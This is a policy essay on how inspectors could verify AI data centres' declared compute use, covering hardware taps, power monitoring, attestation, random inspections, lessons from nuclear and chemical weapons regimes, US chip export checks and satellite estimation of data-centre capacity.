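Network taps give inspectors a record that the operator did not write. They copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare the sample with the work the operator declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The operator has to let others insert equipment into its network and, if the traffic is encrypted, hand over a key. Taps between individual chips would collect the most evidence, but manufacturers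 would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss more.

An operator has good reason to worry that a tap could spy on it or sabotage its work. Baker and colleagues recommend that every party use simple, openly published designs and that the devices stay disconnected from the internet. The operator could also take apart a random sample of the devices. If it still declines the tap, inspectors have to rely more heavily on its logs.

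Power sensors are less intrusive because they do not read data. They show whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work should need. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could disguise training by running it more slowly, for example by 20 per cent. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses deliberate concealment, using electrical recordings from Nvidia H200 chips that include training hidden in work declared as serving users.

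Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code for a short time while they measure the chips' power use. Afterwards, inspectors would watch only for departures from that pattern of power use. This makes the continuing inspection much less intrusive, but the operator still has to agree to one period of full access. If the operator also refuses the power sensors, inspectors may have only the electricity meter for the whole building, which cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

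Another option, which doesn't require looking at any code, is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group can answer written questions over a slow connection because text contains little data. But training a model across many groups requires them to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes.

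The operator would have to change its network and accept cameras and inspections to show that nobody had changed it back. It might also become unable to serve images or video, which need faster connections. The method may not work for long. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes.

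### Attestation, enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Inspectors would need to see much less if the chips could produce trustworthy evidence about the computations they run. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement, such as which software it is running, using a private key that only the chip is supposed to hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A related feature, secure boot, lets the chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. Together, these features could certify that a model came from particular code and data without showing either to the inspector. Baker and colleagues note that a limited version already exists.

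A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor where a program can run and even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. Suppose an inspector wants to test a developer's model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Both sides approve a program in advance, the developer supplies the encrypted model, and the inspector supplies the encrypted questions. The enclave releases only the score. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

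Large training runs are harder to put in an enclave. Ansari, drawing on earlier work, reports that enclaves on AI chips did not yet support computations spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof shows the inspector that a statement is true, such as that a run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without disclosing anything else about the run. In 2023 Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient for the largest training runs, and Ansari still relied on that judgement in 2026. Even an efficient proof would not solve the completeness problem, because it would cover only the run in question.

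All these methods can protect the operator's secrets only if the operator cooperates. It has to buy chips with the right features and keep those features switched on. Many existing chips may not be secure enough, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors also have to trust hardware that the operator controls, but security hardware has a discouraging record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for enclaves and related protections. An owner with unlimited private access to a chip has an even better chance of defeating its security.

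Ansari therefore argues that inspectors should expect tampering to leave traces on chips, not expect the chips to be tamper-proof. Even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without detection. It could do more damage by inserting a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip in the production run. On this view, attestation reduces what inspectors have to read, but they still have to enter the building and check a random sample of chips for traces of tampering.

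The operator also has to trust the hardware. Some proposals use the same kind of signed permission to let an outside authority slow or disable a chip. Ansari expects many countries to reject a system that gives a few chip-producing states this power. An operator might accept a chip that reports on its work but refuse one that a foreign government can switch off, so inspectors would have to show that the chips they install can't be switched off this way.

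### What inspectors could do now

The methods that need the least new technology establish where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart assessed the methods in November 2024, and Ansari did so in April 2026.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Highly feasible in under a year | Near-term |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | Highly feasible in under a year | Deployable now |
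| Joint monitoring of exits | Highly feasible in under two years | No separate rating |
| Seals and other signs of tampering | Highly feasible in one to five years | No separate rating |
| Location checks by signal delay | Highly feasible in two to four years | Near-term |
| Recognising training from outside measurements | Many versions easy to fool | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
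| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably possible with small changes to existing technology | Near-term, using outside equipment |
| Repeating parts of training | Difficult; needs a data centre both sides trust | Needs research |
| Enclaves | Basic versions soon; may not withstand a state | Needs research |

Inspectors could also interview staff and read code today. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. For example, an inspector who can read all the code does not need an enclave to find out what the code does. But relying on physical access makes the operator's consent more important in the near term, because the methods that best protect its secrets are the least developed. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would first give inspectors continuing physical access, then require fewer inspections as better chip-level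 controls became available.

An operator unwilling to reveal what its chips are doing could switch them off, since a chip without power cannot train anything. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks an agreement to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. He says he is not an expert, but his conclusion fits the ratings in the table. A shutdown could cost a company that relies on income from those data centres far more than an inspection would.

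### Looking for undeclared clusters

An operator might hide a cluster in a declared data centre or at a separate site. For declared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from nuclear inspectors, who check a facility's design and visit during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. The operator would have to hand over its floor plans and let inspectors in before the walls were finished. Otherwise, inspectors might count all the chips in the rooms they knew about but miss those in a hidden room.

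For separate sites, inspectors need a reason to suspect a particular building, perhaps from satellite images or chip sales, and then someone has to let them in. If no one does, they cannot confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

Staff may know about clusters that appear in no document. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. A secret project would probably involve fewer people, but its managers would still have to trust everyone who knew about it. Inspectors need the operator to make staff available for regular in-person meetings, so that employees have a chance to report what they know. If AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what the chips are doing, though somebody will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

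Inspectors can rarely search everywhere, so they choose some rooms at random. If there are N rooms, k of them contain undeclared AI clusters and the inspectors enter n, their chance of finding at least one cluster is:

detection probability = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b rooms from a. The fraction is the chance that none of the chosen rooms contains an undeclared cluster. If 5 of 100 rooms contain undeclared clusters and inspectors enter 20, that chance is about 32 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 68 per cent. They would have to enter 45 rooms to raise the chance of detection to 95 per cent. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every cluster they see.

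If the operator puts all its undeclared chips in one room, the chance of finding them in a 20-room inspection falls to 20 per cent. Twelve monthly inspections, each with a new random selection of rooms, would raise that chance to about 93 per cent if the chips stayed in the same room all year.

But random selection works only if the operator cannot decide which rooms are open. If the operator may choose 10 of the 100 rooms to close, it can close the 5 with clusters and 5 others. The chance of detection then falls to zero, even if the inspectors search all the other 90 rooms. Closing just 3 of the rooms with clusters would reduce the chance from 68 per cent to about 37 per cent. If a lottery chose the 10 closed rooms, the chance would stay at 68 per cent, because 20 rooms drawn at random from a random 90 are still a random 20 of the original 100.

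Inspectors could treat a closed room, like a refusal of entry, as a sign of guilt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a similar US export rule from November 2026, which presumes that a chip supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre withholds information about its customers. But an operator with military or medical customers may have honest reasons to close a room, so inspectors should not conclude too much from that alone. Power readings would help show whether the room holds several thousand AI chips, which use megawatts of electricity, but the operator would have to agree to provide them.

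## When a government must agree: weapons inspections and chip export checks

A data centre in Malaysia may hold American chips, belong to a company in Singapore and serve customers in China. US officials who want to count the chips need the Malaysian government's consent as well as the operator's, because one state's officials cannot inspect buildings in another without its permission. The government may refuse for unrelated reasons, such as a trade dispute. An operator that does not want an inspection can then blame the government.

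States have negotiated over this second consent, the government's, for decades, mostly for weapons inspections. Many consented in advance by treaty. Iraq consented on the orders of the UN Security Council after losing the 1991 Gulf War. The United States also asks foreign governments to consent to checks when it sells sensitive goods abroad.

### Nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors check the site operator's records against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras in place, according to figures quoted in the notes to Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement. A state cannot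 lawfully refuse these routine inspections, but it can reject individual inspectors, and inspectors normally have access only to agreed points at declared sites.

Iraq took advantage of that limit in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Iraq's declaration was largely correct but left out a great deal, including its attempts to enrich uranium for a bomb, which took place partly in other buildings at the same centre.

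The agency's rules already gave it a remedy. In a special inspection, it can ask for access to further places if the state's information is not enough for it to do its job. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

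North Korea faced few consequences for refusing. The Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production under the agency's monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal put off the disputed inspection, which never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 13 years' warning from the samples and photographs, but they still did not know how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992.

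After Iraq and North Korea, the agency's members agreed on an Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more, including where it makes centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of nuclear material years later. The state can protect commercial secrets by limiting what inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access, as long as the agency can still find out what it needs to know. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but each had to agree to it separately.

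Iran applied the protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal without ratifying it. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. Some of the agency's cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. In September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as its basic agreement allowed. Routine inspections continued, so the agency still knew how much uranium Iran was enriching at declared sites, but it lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was building and where they went. Logs that a data-centre operator stores itself have the same weakness as those recordings, because the operator can stop giving inspectors access at any time.

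In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in nine days later, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not confirm where it was. Iran faced much heavier penalties than North Korea had, since UN sanctions returned that September, but the penalties did not restore the lost evidence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that in November 2026 President Trump was still naming an Iran without nuclear weapons as a shared interest with China.

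### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the nuclear rules. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by voting within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires three quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

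The convention also sets out what the host may protect. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products. Instead of opening a whole site, it can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to search. Because the inspectors choose the buildings, a random search is still useful. A host that closes something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

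No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, probably for several reasons. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to make its case, and the accused can demand inspections in return. Inspectors may not enter for about five days, which is long enough to clear out a small laboratory, and an inspection that finds nothing would help the suspect and embarrass the accuser. The US law that implements the treaty adds another obstacle by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception.

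Routine inspections under the convention worked well for the weapons that states declared. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023. The inspections were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. Other members relied on fact-finding missions and years of questions about its declaration, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the organisation that runs the convention said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites in the country, several times the number Syria had declared.

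### Iraq after 1991

The Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War, and Iraq had little choice but to consent. It had to let UN inspectors go anywhere, and economic sanctions would remain until it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles.

Even so, Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots while a team photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi forces held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear programme. The inspectors still exposed that programme within months. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when inspectors showed that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Inspectors could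 look for missing AI chips in a similar way, by comparing purchases with declared uses.

Iraq's refusals led to more than a decade of sanctions and, in December 1998, to American and British air strikes. The inspectors left just before the strikes and did not return until November 2002. They found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded the following March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It had done so largely in secret and without adequate records, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone.

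A government that presumed uncooperative states were hiding violations would have been right about North Korea in 1993 but wrong about Iraq's stockpiles in 2002. Iraq had lied for years, so other governments had good reason to be suspicious, but they could not infer from its obstruction alone what it was hiding.

### American checks on exported goods

The closest existing practice to inspecting AI chips abroad is the end-use check. US officials visit a foreign buyer to find out whether it is a genuine business, still has the goods and uses them as agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, conducts these checks before granting an export licence or after the goods arrive. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), specialists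 choose the shipments and notify the foreign government or the company. Officers then arrange the visit with the US embassy and the host government. They rate a check "unverified" if they cannot complete it, for example because they cannot find the buyer or the buyer will not cooperate.

China's government used its role in these arrangements to limit what officials could see. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the Chinese commerce ministry routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one. That may be enough time to find a machine tool, but it would not be enough to compare the serial numbers of several thousand chips.

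On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to penalise companies when their governments blocked a check. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022), if the host government doesn't allow a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from most American technology. A company could therefore lose that access in about four months because its government did nothing. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said the second step would follow "if the delay is extreme enough", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

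BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, and removed nine. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second 60 days began immediately for companies already listed. Their deadline therefore fell in early December.

The policy applies whether the company or its government prevents a check, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*. This is hard on a company that would have allowed the check. But it gives a large employer a strong reason to press its government to allow checks, and BIS has little other influence over a Chinese ministry.

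Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. In December 2022 BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying that they were legitimate, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Officials had evidently obtained visits or information they had lacked before, but the removals do not show how long they had on site or how much they could examine. Commerce added YMTC to the Entity List the same month, but it cited the risk that YMTC would pass American technology to companies already on that list, so the case is poor evidence about blocked checks.

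BIS has also been slow to follow up its own checks. The inspector general's audit covered 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 94 unverified, about one in seven. BIS is supposed to put the parties on an internal watch list within days, but it did so promptly in only 26 cases, and one took 706 days. The October 2022 policy was in force for nearly all of fiscal 2023, yet only 8 of that year's 65 unverified checks led to a listing on the Unverified List. The policy did not require listing in every case, because governments had not blocked all of those checks. But BIS never listed one buyer that had not answered the request and had no premises at its supposed Hong Kong address, even though an officer recommended it.

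The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks less than 1 per cent of exported items a year. Its specialists search millions of shipping records largely by hand. Even if every government cooperated, BIS would still leave most exports unchecked. AI chips are easier to trace than most goods in one respect, because a few manufacturers know where they sent the large orders.

A cooperative government such as Singapore's can help with only some chip checks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that his government could facilitate US checks, and it had already worked with American officials on a visit to the data-centre company Megaspeed in June 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, and it spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years. It denies sending any to China, but suspicion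 persisted. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) cites a report that Commerce officials were criticised for inaction over the company. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Most never entered the country, so checking where they ended up requires another government's permission.

### Permission as a condition of purchase

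A seller can ask for consent before shipping the goods, when the buyer has the most to lose by refusing. US rules on AI chips increasingly work this way. In November 2026, a new rule extended them from chip shipments to the customers who use the chips remotely. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also needs one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports.

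A data centre that later starts to serve such customers above the limit needs permission even for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also puts pressure on governments, because Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their exports to the United States. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply and said they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures may give inspectors some of the records they need without any American entering a data centre.

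The same rule ended the Data Center Validated End-User programme (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Under that programme, operators that passed a security review could import chips without a licence for each shipment, and in return they agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. Licences can also include inspection conditions, but officials have to add them case by case.

Location verification would make this kind of consent routine, because buyers would be accepting a chip that helps show its location. The Chip Security Act, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require it for export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Suppliers would also have to report chips found in the wrong place. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting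 GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as relying mainly on licences and customer checks. Nvidia has gone further on its own and plans to make specialised cloud companies outside the United States install its location tool.

Buyers' governments can also object to this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could track their users or let someone switch the chips off. Nvidia denied this, but a government that distrusts such features can tell its companies to buy other chips. The United States has also reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, which doesn't require anyone's consent. These trackers may help catch smugglers, but they also give foreign buyers a reason to suspect the official location checks.

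How well a condition of purchase works depends on how much the buyer needs the product. It works well with a Malaysian operator that wants the latest Nvidia chips. It has no effect on chips that China designs and makes for itself, and little effect on chips that smugglers have already delivered.

### What the proposed AI treaties borrow

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's rules for advanced AI and eventually try out inspections of data centres. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would use chip sellers' leverage by barring states without a certified system from importing advanced chips. The agency would also share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy. Access to chips and these benefits would give governments a continuing reason to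 admit inspectors.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar bargain for importers. The United States restricts chip exports to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If inspectors could verify how exported chips are used, the United States could replace some of those bans with narrower rules. A government that now sees inspection as an intrusion might then see it as a condition of getting chips at all.

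Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement to prevent superintelligence also uses chip exports as an incentive. It adds challenge inspections modelled on those in the chemical weapons treaty, with several of the terms changed.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | 31 of the 41 council members, without the accuser and the accused | Either the United States or China |
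| Time before inspectors enter | Up to about five days | 24 hours |
| Who approves the inspectors | States can reject names in advance, but not after notice of an inspection | Both the accused and the accuser |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in any one country |

The shorter deadline suits AI because an operator can delete files much faster than it can decontaminate a laboratory. While the inspectors wait, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Twenty inspections a year may be plenty if intelligence points to particular buildings, but if inspectors chose at random among 200 suspicious buildings, they would have a 10 per cent chance in a year of finding the one with a hidden cluster.

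The voting rule is a much more serious change. An inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, and the draft does not stop a member from voting on its own case, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Any accused country can also reject the inspectors, so countries outside the council can delay an inspection too. As a fallback, the draft lets its technical body order chips switched off if it cannot verify their use, but either council member can veto that body's decisions.

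The draft relies on other evidence to make up for this. The United States and China would each run their own verification, receive everything the technical body learns, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Inspectors could interview researchers, but a researcher's home government may oversee the interview, which is likely to discourage anyone who wants to report that government.

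Scher and colleagues defend the council's design on the grounds that it reflects where power lies. They may be right that neither country would accept less control over limits on its most important industry. But both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and so accepted inspections that neither could veto alone. An AI treaty could copy that voting rule, though the US law on chemical inspections suggests that Congress might add a way for the US to refuse inspections.

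### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China are not close to such a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) cover exchanging views on risks and benefits but do not mention inspections. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Each country would describe its tests to the other but would have no right to check the other's description.

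Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US chip rule took effect. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, while his ministries objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. An inspector would find that promise very hard to verify, because it concerns what officers do in a command centre. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

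An incident channel could still help a little. North Korea's refusal became a crisis partly because neither side had much practice settling technical disputes. Officials who already use the channel to discuss accidents could also use it to ask about a suspicious data centre, although the other side would not have to answer.

### Where the comparison with uranium and chemicals fails

Belfield points out that each sensitive nuclear good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore make inspection a condition of supply more easily than nuclear exporters can.

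Most other differences make the inspector's job harder. Uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, but a chip keeps no lasting record of an ordinary computation unless someone set it up to save one. A finished model is also easier to hide than a bomb. A state can make only as many bombs as it has material for, but it can copy a model onto a few drives and carry them out before the inspectors arrive.

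Managed access would also need different rules for AI inspections. A chemical weapons inspector can work in a room full of covered screens because testing a sample shows whether it contains a listed chemical. An AI inspector needs to examine the computers themselves. If the host could log them off, as the chemical treaty allows, the inspector would lose nearly all the evidence except the number of chips.

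The computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not changed much in decades. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If that trend continued, preventing the same models would require lowering the limit to about five chips after one year and two after the next. Each reduction would bring in more owners, many of them in countries that had never needed to consent before. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though this research would be much harder to inspect than chips.

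The nuclear treaty also exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from the inspections it requires of its other members. Both countries let the IAEA into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agreement would have to begin with these two countries because they have the leading developers. The United States accepted Soviet and later Russian inspectors at its missile bases in exchange for equal access, but China has never made a comparable arrangement with the United States.

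## What can be checked without the developer's agreement

Commercial satellites can photograph the roof of a data centre even if a government keeps foreign inspectors out. Outsiders can also read building permits, follow chip sales, test products that anyone can buy, and listen to employees and victims. None of this requires the developer's permission, though it may require someone else's. For example, a local authority has to put its permits online before anyone can use them.

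### Estimating the number of chips in a building

Epoch AI publishes a database estimating the computing power in large AI data centres around the world. According to the database's *Methodology*, staff learn of a site from the news, company announcements or earlier research, then study satellite images of it. Cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

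The cooling equipment is the most useful of these because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number of fans. The first step is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed how much water the towers could handle, and a standard conversion of that figure gives almost the same cooling capacity.

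The second step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For some servers, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power draw by 1.74 to account for overhead. At that rate, a site with 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. If the chip model is unknown, Epoch AI's staff infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

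The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the staff had tuned it on the same reference data. They say more cautiously that 80 per cent of power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The 57,000 chips could therefore be anything from 41,000 to 80,000, and one estimate in five would be further off. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI's staff once used their cooling-tower model for what turned out to be air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

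Outsiders can narrow their estimates of a data center's power by using several independent sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some of the six came from reports that companies chose to publish. The most reliable power estimates start from a known number of chips, which outsiders often learn only because a company has announced it.

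### What power and floor area leave open

Chips cannot run without electricity and cooling, so the power supply limits how many can operate at once. Floor area is a looser limit because some operators pack their buildings much more densely than others. The developers of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, planned 100 MW on 100,000 square metres, or one kilowatt per square metre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a 10 MW facility that would fit in about 2,000 square metres, which is five times as dense.

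Even an exact power figure leaves a site's computing capacity uncertain, because some chips deliver more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Its *Google Omaha* page lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. Its *Huawei Horinger* page lists 81,000 on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt, based on an estimate that the site uses Huawei's own chips. An analyst who measured the power correctly but guessed the wrong chip could therefore misjudge capacity by nearly a factor of two.

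A site's capacity also doesn't show how it is used. A developer with a site like Horinger might claim that none of its training runs exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If each H100-equivalent has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, the site could pass that limit in 36 days. It could also spend the whole year answering customers' questions, and its roof would look the same in either case. A site with 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years, so outsiders can be confident that it did not break the limit on its own. Outside estimates can therefore rule out such a run only at small sites.

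Outsiders may not know which developer uses a particular building, and so whose claim to test. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use, and rental deals for particular buildings are often secret. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

### Comparing images with what companies say

Satellite images are better for testing claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed the Ajman site, where the builder, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed bare ground where part of the foundations should have been. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also changed its target from opening by September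 2025 to finishing a first phase in December 2026.

Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. In Memphis, xAI had installed 35 gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre, and local officials said the company was running only 15. Thermal images showed nearly all 35 running, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025). The Center is a campaigning law group that opposed the turbines, but anyone could count the turbines in aerial photographs. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, fewer than the 15 that the authorities had approved by then.

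Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how journalists later used a thermal drone at xAI's turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Satellites may soon make such flights unnecessary. The thermal-imaging company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish objects 3.5 metres across, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that the company's images can show when a data centre starts work. This is a seller's claim, and even if it is right, a warm roof doesn't show what kind of computing is happening inside.

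### Small and hidden sites

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Because the database concentrates on large sites and on the United States, much of the remaining capacity may be in ordinary buildings that nobody has tried to hide.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look unusual on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10 MW figure rests on one study of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Recognising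 a data centre in a chosen image is also much easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large sites without some idea of where to look.

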